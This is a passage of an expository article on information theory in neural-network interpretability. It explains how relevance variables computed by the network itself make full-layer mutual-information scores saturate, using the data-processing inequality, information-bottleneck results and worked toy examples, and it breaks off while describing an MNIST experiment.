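# Circularity in judging what matters inside a neural network by variables the network itself computes

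## Information, processing chains and relevance variables

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, starts from these numbers. Only some of the information in them matters to the network's behaviour. The rest is noise, or detail that no later step uses. A researcher needs a standard for what matters in order to separate it from the rest.

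For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the standard is usually the prediction. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), for example, scores the internal states behind a model's written reasoning by their effect on the log-probability of the final answer. But this standard can miss components that contribute to a prediction without being necessary for it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) traced predicted tokens back to the components that push a model towards them. At the median, fifty-three components carried the token's score, but only thirteen of them were indispensable to the prediction, so a test of whether the token survives would dismiss the other forty or so as noise.

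Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, trained probes (small classifiers) to detect from a model's internals whether its answer to a question was correct. On one set of factual questions, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe that could use the hidden states scored 0.965, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe limited to the predicted token probabilities and the meanings of sampled answers scored 0.929. The gap was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.907 against 0.899), so the amount of information about correctness missing from the predictions varies between models.

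Distance between activations is a poor measure of what matters inside a network, because two nearby internal states may lead to different behaviour and two distant ones to the same behaviour (Murphy 2026, *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*). Another variable from inside the network can be used as the standard instead. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares thirteen signals of how informative a token is, some taken from the predicted probabilities and others from the model's attention patterns or activations. Information theory provides a precise way to define such a standard, but one of its theorems limits what the standard can achieve.

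### Entropy, mutual information and the data-processing inequality

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. The mutual information, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is symmetric in X and T, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent.

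Chodrow (2019) works out these quantities for playing cards in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*. With four equally likely suits, the entropy of the suit is 2 bits. Learning the colour leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the colour carries 1 bit of information about the suit, and the rank carries none.

Now let X be the whole card, T its suit, and Z a report of whether the card is a spade, written by a clerk who has seen only the suit. The report does tell an outsider something about the card. It tells nothing further to someone who already knows the suit, which is what it means for X and Z to be conditionally independent given T. In symbols, I(X;Z|T) = 0. Three variables with this property form a Markov chain, X → T → Z, and for every such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

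I(X;T) ≥ I(X;Z)

Processing a signal cannot increase its information about anything upstream. The proof takes a few lines. By the chain rule, the information that a pair of variables gives about X equals the information from one of them plus whatever the other adds, and the two can come in either order:

I(X;(T,Z)) = I(X;T) + I(X;Z|T)

I(X;(T,Z)) = I(X;Z) + I(X;T|Z)

In a Markov chain, the last term of the first line is zero. Equating the two lines then gives I(X;T) = I(X;Z) + I(X;T|Z). Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T). The two are equal exactly when I(X;T|Z) = 0, meaning that T provides no information about X beyond what Z provides.

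The card example fits the theorem. The suit carries 2 bits about the card, and the spade report carries 0.81 bits. A reader of the report would gain the other 1.19 bits, on average, by learning the suit, because three times in four the card is not a spade and three suits remain possible. In lecture notes on information theory, Xie draws a discouraging lesson from the theorem, that processing loses information, and an encouraging one, that it is sometimes possible to discard part of a signal without losing anything relevant to the question.

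Researchers often care about a further variable R that depends on the input, and the theorem covers this case too. If R is connected to T and Z only through X, the chain is R → X → T → Z, and information about R cannot increase along it. For example, if R is the colour of the card, the card and the suit each carry the full 1 bit about R, but the spade report carries only 0.31 bits. The clerk's reader cannot recover the other 0.69 bits by processing the report.

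### A network as a chain

In a plain feedforward network each layer computes its values from the layer before it and from nothing else. The layers therefore form a Markov chain, as Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, observed. Write Y for the correct label, h₁, h₂ and so on for the layers, and Ŷ for the network's prediction. Then

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;h₁) ≥ I(Y;h₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

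and information about the label that one layer loses is gone for all the layers after it. Collecting several layers does not help. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, proves that a set of layers carries exactly as much information about the action as the earliest layer in the set, because all the others are functions of that one.

Transformers, the architecture of most language models, still form a chain, even though the output of an early layer can travel past the layers that follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each component reads from a shared vector at each token position and adds its result back in. This vector, the residual stream, is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the components have added so far. An early result that skips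 ten layers is therefore still in the sum at each of those layers.

*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the chain from layer to layer as an approximation because residual connections couple every layer to all earlier ones. The chain is exact for the complete residual stream. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, show that the residual vectors at all token positions of any one layer determine the next-token probabilities, whatever computation produced those vectors. They also copied residual vectors between runs on different tasks in models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the patched and original output distributions was zero. Since this result follows from the architecture, the experiment mainly confirms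 that the derivation describes real models correctly. The derivation does not cover some newer designs, and Liang and colleagues set aside models that share attention data across layers or run several residual streams side by side.

A full layer is a set of activations that everything passing from the input to later stages must go through. Examples are a layer of a feedforward network and the residual stream across all positions. A single neuron does not meet this definition, and treating it as a full layer can make information seem to appear from nowhere. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* considers two independent fair coin flips, A and B, and a third variable that records whether they differ. The third variable alone carries no information about A, but together with B it determines A completely. Suppose one neuron in a layer records whether the flips differ, another holds B, and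 a neuron in the next layer compares the two to recover A. From the first neuron to the one in the next layer, information about A rises from 0 bits to 1. This is consistent with the theorem because the earlier layer as a whole already held that bit.

Attention heads, which move information between token positions, are also not full layers, for the same reason: information can bypass them. Elhage and colleagues describe heads as working in parallel, each reading from and writing to a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and leaving the rest unchanged. The residual vector at one position is not a full layer either. Murphy notes that an attention layer's output is limited by everything visible to the layer jointly. A single position does not set that limit.

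*NEST* (2026) describes two versions of its model. In one, all information from a group of tokens must pass through a single summary vector, which makes that vector a link in the chain. In the other, the tokens' own states bypass the summary, and the final output retains strictly more information about the input. Half of the inequality still holds for a single head or neuron. It cannot carry more information about R than the full layer it reads from, but later stages can carry more than it does.

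Measurements sometimes appear to contradict the theory. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of the image network VGG16 in which the inequality held at all but one layer. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) found that deeper transformer layers were harder to compress at a given accuracy, although the theorem suggests they should take no more bits. That paper attributes part of the discrepancy to practical compression methods, which fall short of the theoretical optimum. Mutual information between high-dimensional activations is also hard to estimate, and where the chain holds exactly, an apparent violation means the estimate is wrong.

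### The information bottleneck

The inequality limits how much information a stage can hold. It is silent on which information a stage ought to hold. For that, many researchers turn to the information bottleneck, a method for compressing a signal X into a shorter representation T while keeping the part that is relevant. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, in *The Information Bottleneck Method*, define relevant information as the information that X gives about another signal, the relevance variable R. The method looks for the T that minimises

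I(X;T) − β I(T;R)

The first term penalizes the bits the representation uses, and the second, weighted by β, rewards the bits it carries about R. At β = 0 the best representation maps every input to a single point, and as β grows it keeps finer detail. The optimal solution satisfies a set of equations in which the compressed code and the meaning of its codewords are each defined in terms of the other.

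The method uses a separate variable, R, because compression alone cannot determine what to keep. Tishby and colleagues' leading example was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so a recording can be compressed enormously without losing a word. But this is a good compression only for someone who wants the words. Rate-distortion theory, the older approach, requires the user to supply a distortion function that measures how bad each possible error is. Nobody knows the right function for speech, because nobody knows exactly which components of the sound human hearing relies on, and an arbitrary function would select features arbitrarily. Often, though, a second variable is available that can be used to define what is relevant, such as the transcript for recognising words, the speaker's identity for recognising people, or the folded structure for protein sequences. The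 method takes the joint distribution of X and R as given and requires only that the two are not independent.

When a T exists that loses nothing about R and discards everything else, it is a minimal sufficient statistic. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) explain both parts of the term in *To Compress or Not to Compress*. T is sufficient if I(T;R) = I(X;R). A complete copy of X is always sufficient, so T must also be minimal, meaning that it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic and is therefore the coarsest one. For the playing card with colour as R, the minimal sufficient statistic sorts the deck into red and black and keeps 1 bit of the card's 5.7. If R is "spade or not", it sorts the deck into spades and everything else and keeps 0.81 bits. The signal and the method are the same in both cases, so what counts as noise depends only on the choice of relevance variable.

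### Candidates for the relevance variable

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's examples of relevance variables all come from outside the system that does the compressing. When the signal is the input of a neural network and T is one of its layers, the relevance variable can also come from inside the network. A relevance variable is external if its value is determined without the network, and internal if it is computed from the network's own activations or output.

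| Candidate for R | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The correct answer for the input, or the token that came next in a human-written text | External |
| Output class | The category to which the network gives the highest score | Internal |
| Output distribution | The network's probabilities for all classes or tokens | Internal |
| Sampled token | One token drawn at random from the output distribution | Internal, plus a random draw |
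| Later activation | The state of a chosen layer or component further along | Internal |

The label is the traditional relevance variable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses it, to compress a layer of human-readable concepts while preserving information about the correct class. A network learns its weights from labels, but an input's label does not depend on the network. Tishby and Zaslavsky keep the label Y strictly separate from the prediction Ŷ, and I(Y;Ŷ) measures a network's quality only because the two are separate. Suppose a network should name the colour of a card but has learned to report whether it is a spade. Its output scores 0.31 bits out of a possible 1, a low score that reveals the fault. If the output class replaced the label, every full layer would score the maximum whatever the weights, which is called saturation.

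The relevance variables that a network computes itself differ in how much information they hold. The output distribution includes the probability of each class, whereas the output class alone is the same at 51% as at 99%. Murphy uses the distribution as the reference and trains a noisy copy of a network to keep its output probabilities close to the original's, in KL divergence. A sampled token can vary between two runs on the same input, unless the model always picks the most likely token. Liang and colleagues describe partly internal methods, which sample several answers from the network but group them by meaning with the help of an outside judge, so the grouping rule comes from outside the network.

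A later activation can hold more information than any of these. For instance, the final normalisation in a transformer removes the length of the last hidden state vector before the model computes its token probabilities. A later activation is the obvious candidate for the relevance variable if a researcher finds token predictions too narrow a standard, but it is also a product of the computation under study.

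Can we learn anything about how a network works from a measure of what its activations should keep, if the network itself computes the variable that defines relevance? If the data-processing inequality already determines part of the answer, which part must be found by experiment?

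## What the inequality implies when the network supplies the relevance variable

When a network computes its own relevance variable, much of the answer follows from simple algebra, without an experiment. The algebra assumes that the network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations, and that its weights stay fixed while the input varies. Most trained networks in use satisfy both assumptions, apart from the random sampling of tokens.

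### Every full layer up to the relevance variable scores the maximum

Let T₁, T₂, … be the successive full layers of a network, and let R = g(Tₖ) be a discrete quantity computed from layer k, such as the output class or whether a certain neuron is active. Take any full layer Tₗ at or before layer k. Everything that reaches layer k from the input passes through Tₗ, so Tₖ is a function of Tₗ, and R is too. Someone who knows Tₗ can run the rest of the network and obtain R exactly. No uncertainty about R remains:

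H(R|Tₗ) = 0

I(Tₗ;R) = H(R) − H(R|Tₗ) = H(R)

No variable can carry more than H(R) bits about R, so every full layer from the input to layer k scores the maximum. This saturation occurs whether the network is well trained, badly trained or has random weights, because the proof doesn't depend on the weights. The maximum itself does depend on them. For example, a network that assigns every input to the same class has an output entropy of zero. But within any one network these layers all get the same score, so the score cannot rank them.

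After layer k the tie can break. The later layers are functions of Tₖ, so R → Tₖ → Tₖ₊₁ → … is a Markov chain, and the data-processing inequality gives

H(R) = I(Tₖ;R) ≥ I(Tₖ₊₁;R) ≥ …

How far the score falls does depend on the weights. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) treats any layer of a feedforward network as a pivot from which a researcher can look back towards the input or forward towards the target. If R is computed from the pivot layer, looking back always gives the same result, so only looking forward can reveal something new.

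Liang and colleagues prove the functional half of this result for language models. If a target is a function of a later observation of the network, then any earlier observation in their hierarchy is enough to recover it. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) give the nearest published proof about the scores themselves in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*. They use the correct label Y as the relevance variable and consider a classifier that makes no errors on the data. Its last hidden layer therefore determines the label and holds H(Y) bits about it. By the data-processing inequality, every earlier layer also holds H(Y) bits about the label. Their argument covers any set of neurons that separates the input from the output, as a full layer does.

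Their proof uses Fano's inequality, which also covers classifiers that make a few errors:

H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n − 1)

Here e is the error rate, n is the number of classes, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With ten equally common classes and an error rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.11 bits, so every layer must hold at least 3.21 of the label's 3.32 bits.

Replacing the label with the network's own output class makes the error rate zero by definition. A classifier that gets every label wrong still agrees perfectly with itself. In the argument of Kolchinsky and colleagues, the network has to earn its saturated scores by being accurate. When R is the output class, it gets them for free. (They also show that a label determined by the input gives the information bottleneck trivial optimal solutions.)

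### A sampled token gives the same tie at a lower score

A token sampled from the output distribution needs a separate proof, because it is not a function of the activations. But any full layer Tₗ determines the output distribution, and so does the input X. Once the distribution is known, the only thing left to determine R is the random draw, which is independent of everything in the network. The probability of each token is therefore the same given Tₗ as given X, and the remaining uncertainty is the same too:

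H(R|Tₗ) = H(R|X)

Subtracting both sides from H(R) gives

I(Tₗ;R) = I(X;R)

at every full layer. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, published the first of these equations for deterministic networks. The second follows in one line.

Suppose a network answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for half of its inputs and 0.1 for the other half. The sampled answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the input, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain because the answer is sampled, so every full layer has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the answer. No layer could have more, because the answer is drawn only after the network has finished.

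Postels and colleagues got better estimates of the output's uncertainty from deeper layers, although the true conditional entropy is the same at all of them. They suggest that a network filters out detail irrelevant to its task, which makes the distribution of its deeper activations easier to estimate. A measured difference between full layers can therefore arise because one layer's distribution is harder to estimate, even when the layers hold the same amount of information.

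### A three-bit network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what saturation does and does not establish. Its input is three independent fair bits, A, B and C.

- Layer 1 holds all three bits.
- Layer 2 holds S, D and C. S and D are identical, and each is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same.
- The output copies S and ignores D and C.

The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between parts of this network and three possible relevance variables.

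| Part of the network | R = output | R = C | R = all of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (A, B, C) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 (S, D, C) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows show saturation, since both layers score the full entropy of R in every column. That entropy is 2 bits in the last column, not 3, because D repeats S. The output's score varies because C and the whole of layer 2 come before the output, and information about them can be lost on the way.

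### Components can differ where layers cannot

With R = output, the components of layer 1 score very differently from the layer as a whole. As in the earlier coin-flip example, A and B are each uninformative alone, but together they settle the answer. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, compare this kind of information to an encrypted message and its key, which are useless apart. They call it synergy. Redundancy is the opposite case, in which several components carry the same information, as S and D do. For two components T₁ and T₂,

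I((T₁,T₂);R) − I(T₁;R) − I(T₂;R) = synergy − redundancy

For A and B this comes to 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, and for S and D to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. A real pair of neurons may have both synergy and redundancy, and the formula gives only synergy minus redundancy. Measuring each separately requires an additional definition of redundancy, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) also explains, using examples of neurons responding to a stimulus.

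Component scores depend on the weights even where layer scores do not. Suppose we rewire the network so that S and D both copy A, and the output still copies S. With R = output, layers 1 and 2 score 1 bit each, as before, but A now scores 1 bit alone and B adds nothing. A researcher who looked only at full-layer scores could not distinguish the original network, which compares two bits, from the rewired one, which copies a single bit.

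Ehrlich and colleagues measure how information is spread within a layer by the average number of neurons an observer must see at once to access a piece of it. In small image classifiers, this number fell from layer to layer and during training. Their relevance variable was the correct label, but the measure also makes sense for an internal variable. In that case, we know in advance how much information the full layer contains about the variable, but not how that information is spread across neurons.

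A component's score, its mutual information with the output, still does not show whether the network uses that component. D and S both score 1 bit, but the output is not computed from D, so deleting D would not change the network's behaviour, while deleting S would.

### The same chain with an external variable

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the chain argument to image models. They ask whether a model keeps track of binding information, meaning which features belong to the same object. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, so a list of features without binding information is not enough to tell the two apart.

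Let O record which of all possible objects are in a picture, let F record which features are in it, and let Z be the model's internal representation. Huang and colleagues define binding information as I(O;Z), or as I(O;Z|F) if they want to exclude whatever the features alone reveal. Their theorem concerns the second quantity. For a deterministic model with layers Z₁ to Zₙ,

I(O;X|F) ≥ I(O;Z₁|F) ≥ … ≥ I(O;Zₙ|F)

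The proof is the same as for the data-processing inequality, with every term conditioned on F. O is external because the objects in a picture do not depend on the model. The theorem therefore rules out an increase but does not guarantee saturation, and a model could lose binding information at its first layer. If R were instead the list of objects that the model itself reports, every full layer would hold all of H(R), even if the model attached every colour to the wrong shape.

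The experiments also show how much a component can differ from a larger part of the network in the information a probe can recover from it. Huang and colleagues gave the vision model DINOv2-Large pictures of 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. The uncertainty about which objects were present was 39.9 bits. Their best probe recovered 19.4 bits from the single token that summarises the picture, while a probe recovered 36.8 bits from all the tokens that represent regions of the picture. These figures are estimates, and a better probe might find more. They measure what a probe can decode, and Huang and colleagues note that the model may not use all of it.

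### An internal variable may say nothing about the output

It is tempting to think that any variable computed inside a network must be informative about the network's output, because it lies on the way there. The inequality does not support this. If R is computed from layer k, it implies only that

0 ≤ I(R;output) ≤ I(Tₖ;output)

This puts an upper limit on how much information R can carry about the output, and the amount can be as low as zero. In the three-bit network, C is present in both layers, and a researcher could choose it as the relevance variable, but it carries no information about the output. Layer 2 as a whole is an intermediate case, with 2 bits of entropy, one of which reaches the output.

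The claim that an internal relevance variable inherits the pathway to the output therefore needs qualifying, because the variable inherits only the computation that comes before it. For C, this is just the connection that copies C from layer 1 to layer 2. It does not include the comparison of A with B, which produces the output. Whether the variable is related to the computation that comes after it has to be measured separately.

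The length of a transformer's final hidden vector, which the last normalisation removes, is a possible counterpart to C. The length and the prediction both depend on the input, so they may still be correlated, and I(R;output) need not be zero as it is for C.

Even if R is the output, and so fully informative about it, the scores do not identify the pathway, because D scores as high as S.

### Fixed weights and trained weights

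People who say that a language model's internal variables depend on token prediction could mean one of two things.

Saying that the network supplies the relevance variable could mean that, in a model with fixed weights, the variable is part of the computation that produces the prediction. The activations then vary with the input, and the variable varies with the activations. The inequality covers this kind of dependence. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018), for instance, treats the inputs, labels and activations as random variables and the weights as constants.

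Or they could mean that training to predict tokens produced the weights. With a different training objective, the same neuron might have computed something else. To express this in information theory, the weights must be random. One way to do this, described by Liang and colleagues, is to draw the weights from a probability distribution given the training data and compare the resulting models.

The data-processing inequality also applies in that setting, but to a different chain. For a given input, the training data affect the activations only through the weights, so the activations cannot hold more information about the training data than the weights do. This bound does not determine whether a particular activation helps predict tokens.

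Either dependence can occur without the other. The full layers of a network with random weights saturate the inequality even though the network has never been trained. If the relevance variable is an external label, the definition of what is relevant does not depend on the network, but training still affects how much information each neuron carries about the label.

The three-bit network can illustrate a limit on what training explains. Suppose its initial weights already copied C into layer 2, and the connection from C to the output started at zero and stayed there. Changing how layer 2 computes C would then not affect the output or the training loss. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, so it would leave the copying weights unchanged, and the network would compute C internally even though training on the output had not shaped it.

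Real training rarely leaves things so neatly separated, and token prediction may well shape nearly everything inside a language model. That is a claim about how training shaped the weights, and mutual information measured in one finished model cannot settle it. Testing it would require comparing a model at different stages of training, or models trained on different objectives.

### Infinite information and layers that lose nothing

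The saturation proof requires R to be discrete because a continuous variable can hold unlimited information. A real number has infinitely many decimal places, and each can carry more information about the input. Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the inputs are continuous and the network uses certain common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) shows that the information can be finite in networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. If R is a continuous activation, its score may still be infinite at every layer up to R, in which case comparing those scores is meaningless.

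Researchers have often dealt with this by sorting activations into bins before measuring. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, explain how this produced a misleading result. Earlier experiments seemed to show networks first gaining information during training and then compressing their inputs, but the true I(X;T) in those networks was constant or infinite throughout. The binned estimates changed because inputs with the same label were forming tighter clusters in activation space, which is a real change but not a loss of information.

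Binned estimates do not have to obey the data-processing inequality either. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes a network in which a two-neuron layer scored lower throughout training than the twelve-neuron layer that followed it, because the smaller layer had fewer bins to fill. Ehrlich and colleagues avoid the problem by building the rounding into the network. Its neurons can take only a few values, so the researchers measure the same values the network computes with, and the inequality holds.

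For language models the information is finite, because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens. It is also complete in theory. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives every possible prompt a different final hidden state at the last token position. This holds for random initial weights and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two prompts that shared a state, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states of a layer. The exceptions to the theorem are special cases, such as two tokens with exactly the same embedding, or activations rounded to a few values.

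The three-bit network is such an exception. Layer 2 discards one of the three input bits, but only because its weights are exact. If S were |A − B| + 0.001 × A, the four combinations of A and B would give S four different values (0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001), and layer 2 would retain all three bits. The network would still behave exactly as before if the output class depended only on whether S was above 0.5.

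Full layers can also saturate in a second way, even when the variable is external. If a layer assigns a different state to every input, it keeps all the information the input carries about any label Y, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that this value does not depend on the weights. An external label therefore does not guarantee an informative comparison of hidden layers. It still allows a test of the output class, which usually merges many inputs and can lose information about the label. If the output class is itself R, it cannot lose information about R, so that test is unavailable too.

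Someone who finds token predictions too narrow a standard might choose the model's final hidden state at the last position as R. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that this state identifies the whole prompt, so H(R) = H(X). A minimal sufficient statistic for R must then distinguish every prompt from every other, even when two prompts differ by only a comma, so nothing in the input counts as noise.

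## The view that the circle empties the measure

The harshest response to saturation is that it leaves nothing to measure. Suppose a researcher reports that layer 12 of a network holds all the information relevant to the network's output. This is true, but it would also be true of layer 11, or of layer 12 with random weights, so it doesn't show what layer 12 does.

### The weight-independence test

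This view rests on the principle that if a measure gives the same value for every setting of a network's weights, that value cannot be evidence about any particular setting.

Saturated scores need some care here, because the maximum H(R) does change with the weights. But H(R) depends only on how often each output occurs, and anyone can count outputs without looking inside the network. What ought to describe the layer is the fraction of H(R) that it holds:

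I(Tₗ;R) / H(R) = 1

This fraction is 1 at every full layer up to R, for all weights that give R more than one value.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy apply the same reasoning to the amount of information a layer holds about the input. In many deterministic networks this amount does not depend on the weights, so they call it vacuous and see no point in estimating it to study how networks learn.

The three-bit network gives an example of a measure that passes the test. Its layer 2 records whether A and B differ, but in the rewired version it copies A instead. The table gives the information at each layer in bits.

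| Relevance variable | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 1 | 0 |
| A | Rewired | 1 | 1 |
| Output | Original | 1 | 1 |
| Output | Rewired | 1 | 1 |

With A as the relevance variable, the score falls to 0 in the original network and stays at 1 in the rewired one. Using A therefore shows that the original network has discarded something and distinguishes the two networks, while using the output as the relevance variable does neither.

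A is also an activation in layer 1, so it counts as internal, but the loss then shows up at layer 2, after A is computed. No internal variable can reveal a loss at a full layer that comes before the layer computing that variable, and when R is the final output, there are no later layers to examine.

Researchers can run a version of this test by comparing a trained network with a random one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. They trained autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then had another language model explain the features and scored the explanations. In many settings the scores were similar for trained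 and random models, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. A different measure, how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Failing the test is therefore evidence against a particular measure, and another measure of the same activations may still pass.

Causal abstraction, a popular method, treats a network as implementing an algorithm if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the effect the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any function, however complicated, then under mild assumptions one exists for every network and every algorithm. Language models with random weights scored 100% when tested for a match with an algorithm that finds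 the indirect object of a sentence. Restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem. The problem comes from too much freedom in choosing the map rather than from a circular target, but it too can make a high score uninformative.

### The bottleneck curve for a target that the input determines

Saturation concerns the layers a network happens to have. A defender of internal relevance variables could reply that it is better to use the information bottleneck, which looks among all possible representations for the one that keeps the relevant information most compactly. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the solution to this problem is also known in advance when the target is a function of the input.

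They take the correct label Y as the target and assume that each input has exactly one label, so Y = f(X). For a budget of b bits, the bottleneck curve F(b) is the largest I(Y;T) that any representation T can reach with I(X;T) ≤ b. Two limits apply. By the data-processing inequality, T cannot hold more information about Y than about X, so F(b) ≤ b. And nothing holds more than H(Y) bits about Y, so F(b) ≤ H(Y). For most targets the curve runs somewhere below these limits. For a target that the input determines, it meets them exactly:

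F(b) = min(b, H(Y))

The proof consists of a family of representations that reach the limits. With probability α, T is a copy of Y. Otherwise T is a fixed symbol, "erased", regardless of the input.

If α = 0.5 and Y is a fair bit, then half the time T reveals Y and leaves no uncertainty about it, and half the time T is "erased" and leaves the full 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(Y;T) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the other axis, I(X;T), T takes the values 0, 1 and "erased" with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Given the input, the only uncertainty left in T is whether the erasure happens, which is 1 bit, so I(X;T) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

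In general the family scores αH(Y) on both axes. (Kolchinsky and colleagues use 0 as the symbol for forgetting. If 0 is also one of the labels, a reader cannot tell a forgotten input from a true 0, and the fair bit at α = 0.5 gives only 0.31 bits. Their proof still works, because the scores still sweep from zero to H(Y) as α grows.)

The curve therefore rises in a straight line, one bit of prediction for each bit of budget, to a corner where both quantities equal H(Y), and is flat after that. Unusually, the entropy of the target alone determines the whole curve. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, prove that no efficient algorithm can compute the curve for arbitrary targets unless P = NP, and they list the deterministic target among the few cases with an exact formula.

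A proof in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) makes the emptiness easier to see. It shows that replacing the input with any sufficient statistic for the target, Y, leaves the bottleneck curve unchanged. When the input determines Y, Y is itself such a statistic, so the problem becomes one of compressing Y to predict Y.

### One corner for almost every setting

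In practice, researchers seldom fix a budget. They maximise

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)

and vary β, expecting each value to produce a different compromise. (Kolchinsky and colleagues put β on the compression term, so a larger β here means more compression, the reverse of the convention of Tishby and colleagues.) When Y = f(X), the two limits on the curve also cap this objective:

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T) ≤ (1 − β) I(Y;T) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

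An exact copy of Y reaches the cap for every β from 0 to 1. For β strictly between 0 and 1, only representations at the corner reach it, so every such value gives the same point. At β = 1 every point on the sloping part also reaches the cap, and at β = 0 every point on the flat part does.

For a fair bit and β = 0.3, the exact copy scores 0.7, the half-forgotten copy scores 0.35, and a representation that keeps the label along with two irrelevant bits scores 0.1. At β = 0.6, the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.8. The exact copy scores highest at both values of β.

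Kolchinsky and colleagues repair the search by squaring the penalty:

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)²

Under the squared objective, each further bit adds a larger penalty than the last, so the best solution can lie partway up the slope. For the fair bit at β = 1, the optimum is at 0.5 bits on both axes, which is exactly where the half-forgotten copy lies. Squaring makes the rest of the curve reachable, but the solutions there are no more interesting.

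Kolchinsky and colleagues illustrate an interesting solution with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. As the budget shrinks, a good representation would ideally merge border collies with golden retrievers and teapots with coffeepots. Such a representation may well be optimal, but some copy-or-forget representation always has the same two scores, so the bottleneck ranks them equally.

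A variant called the deterministic information bottleneck penalizes the entropy of T instead of I(X;T). This penalizes random erasure, so the copy-or-forget solutions are no longer optimal. But every grouping of the labels now lies on the curve. If the categories are equally common, merging border collies with teapots scores as well as merging them with golden retrievers. To prefer the sensible grouping, a researcher needs a measure of how similar the categories are, but Tishby and colleagues introduced the relevance variable so that researchers wouldn't have to supply one.

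### Layers that cannot trade prediction for compression

Kolchinsky and colleagues also addressed Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 proposal that the layers of a trained deep network spread out along the bottleneck curve, with early layers keeping more information about the label and later layers giving some of it up for better compression. This tradeoff cannot occur in a classifier that makes no errors, because every layer holds all H(Y) bits about the label. Later layers can still discard more of the input without losing any information about the label.

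The three-bit network shows the same pattern when its own output is the target. Layer 1, layer 2 and the output carry 3, 2 and 1 bits of information about the input, respectively, and each carries 1 bit about the output. All three lie on the flat part of the curve and differ only in how much they compress the input.

That difference depends on the weights, so the circularity does not make the compression axis uninformative. In language models, the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that every full hidden layer also has the value H(X) on that axis, but this holds whether the relevance variable is internal or external.

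### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated their theorems on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Their network passed each image through a hidden layer of two units and added random noise to that layer, which kept I(X;T) finite. They trained the network 20 times for each β to maximise an approximation of the usual objective, and kept the best run.

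Across all values of β they found only three kinds of solution.

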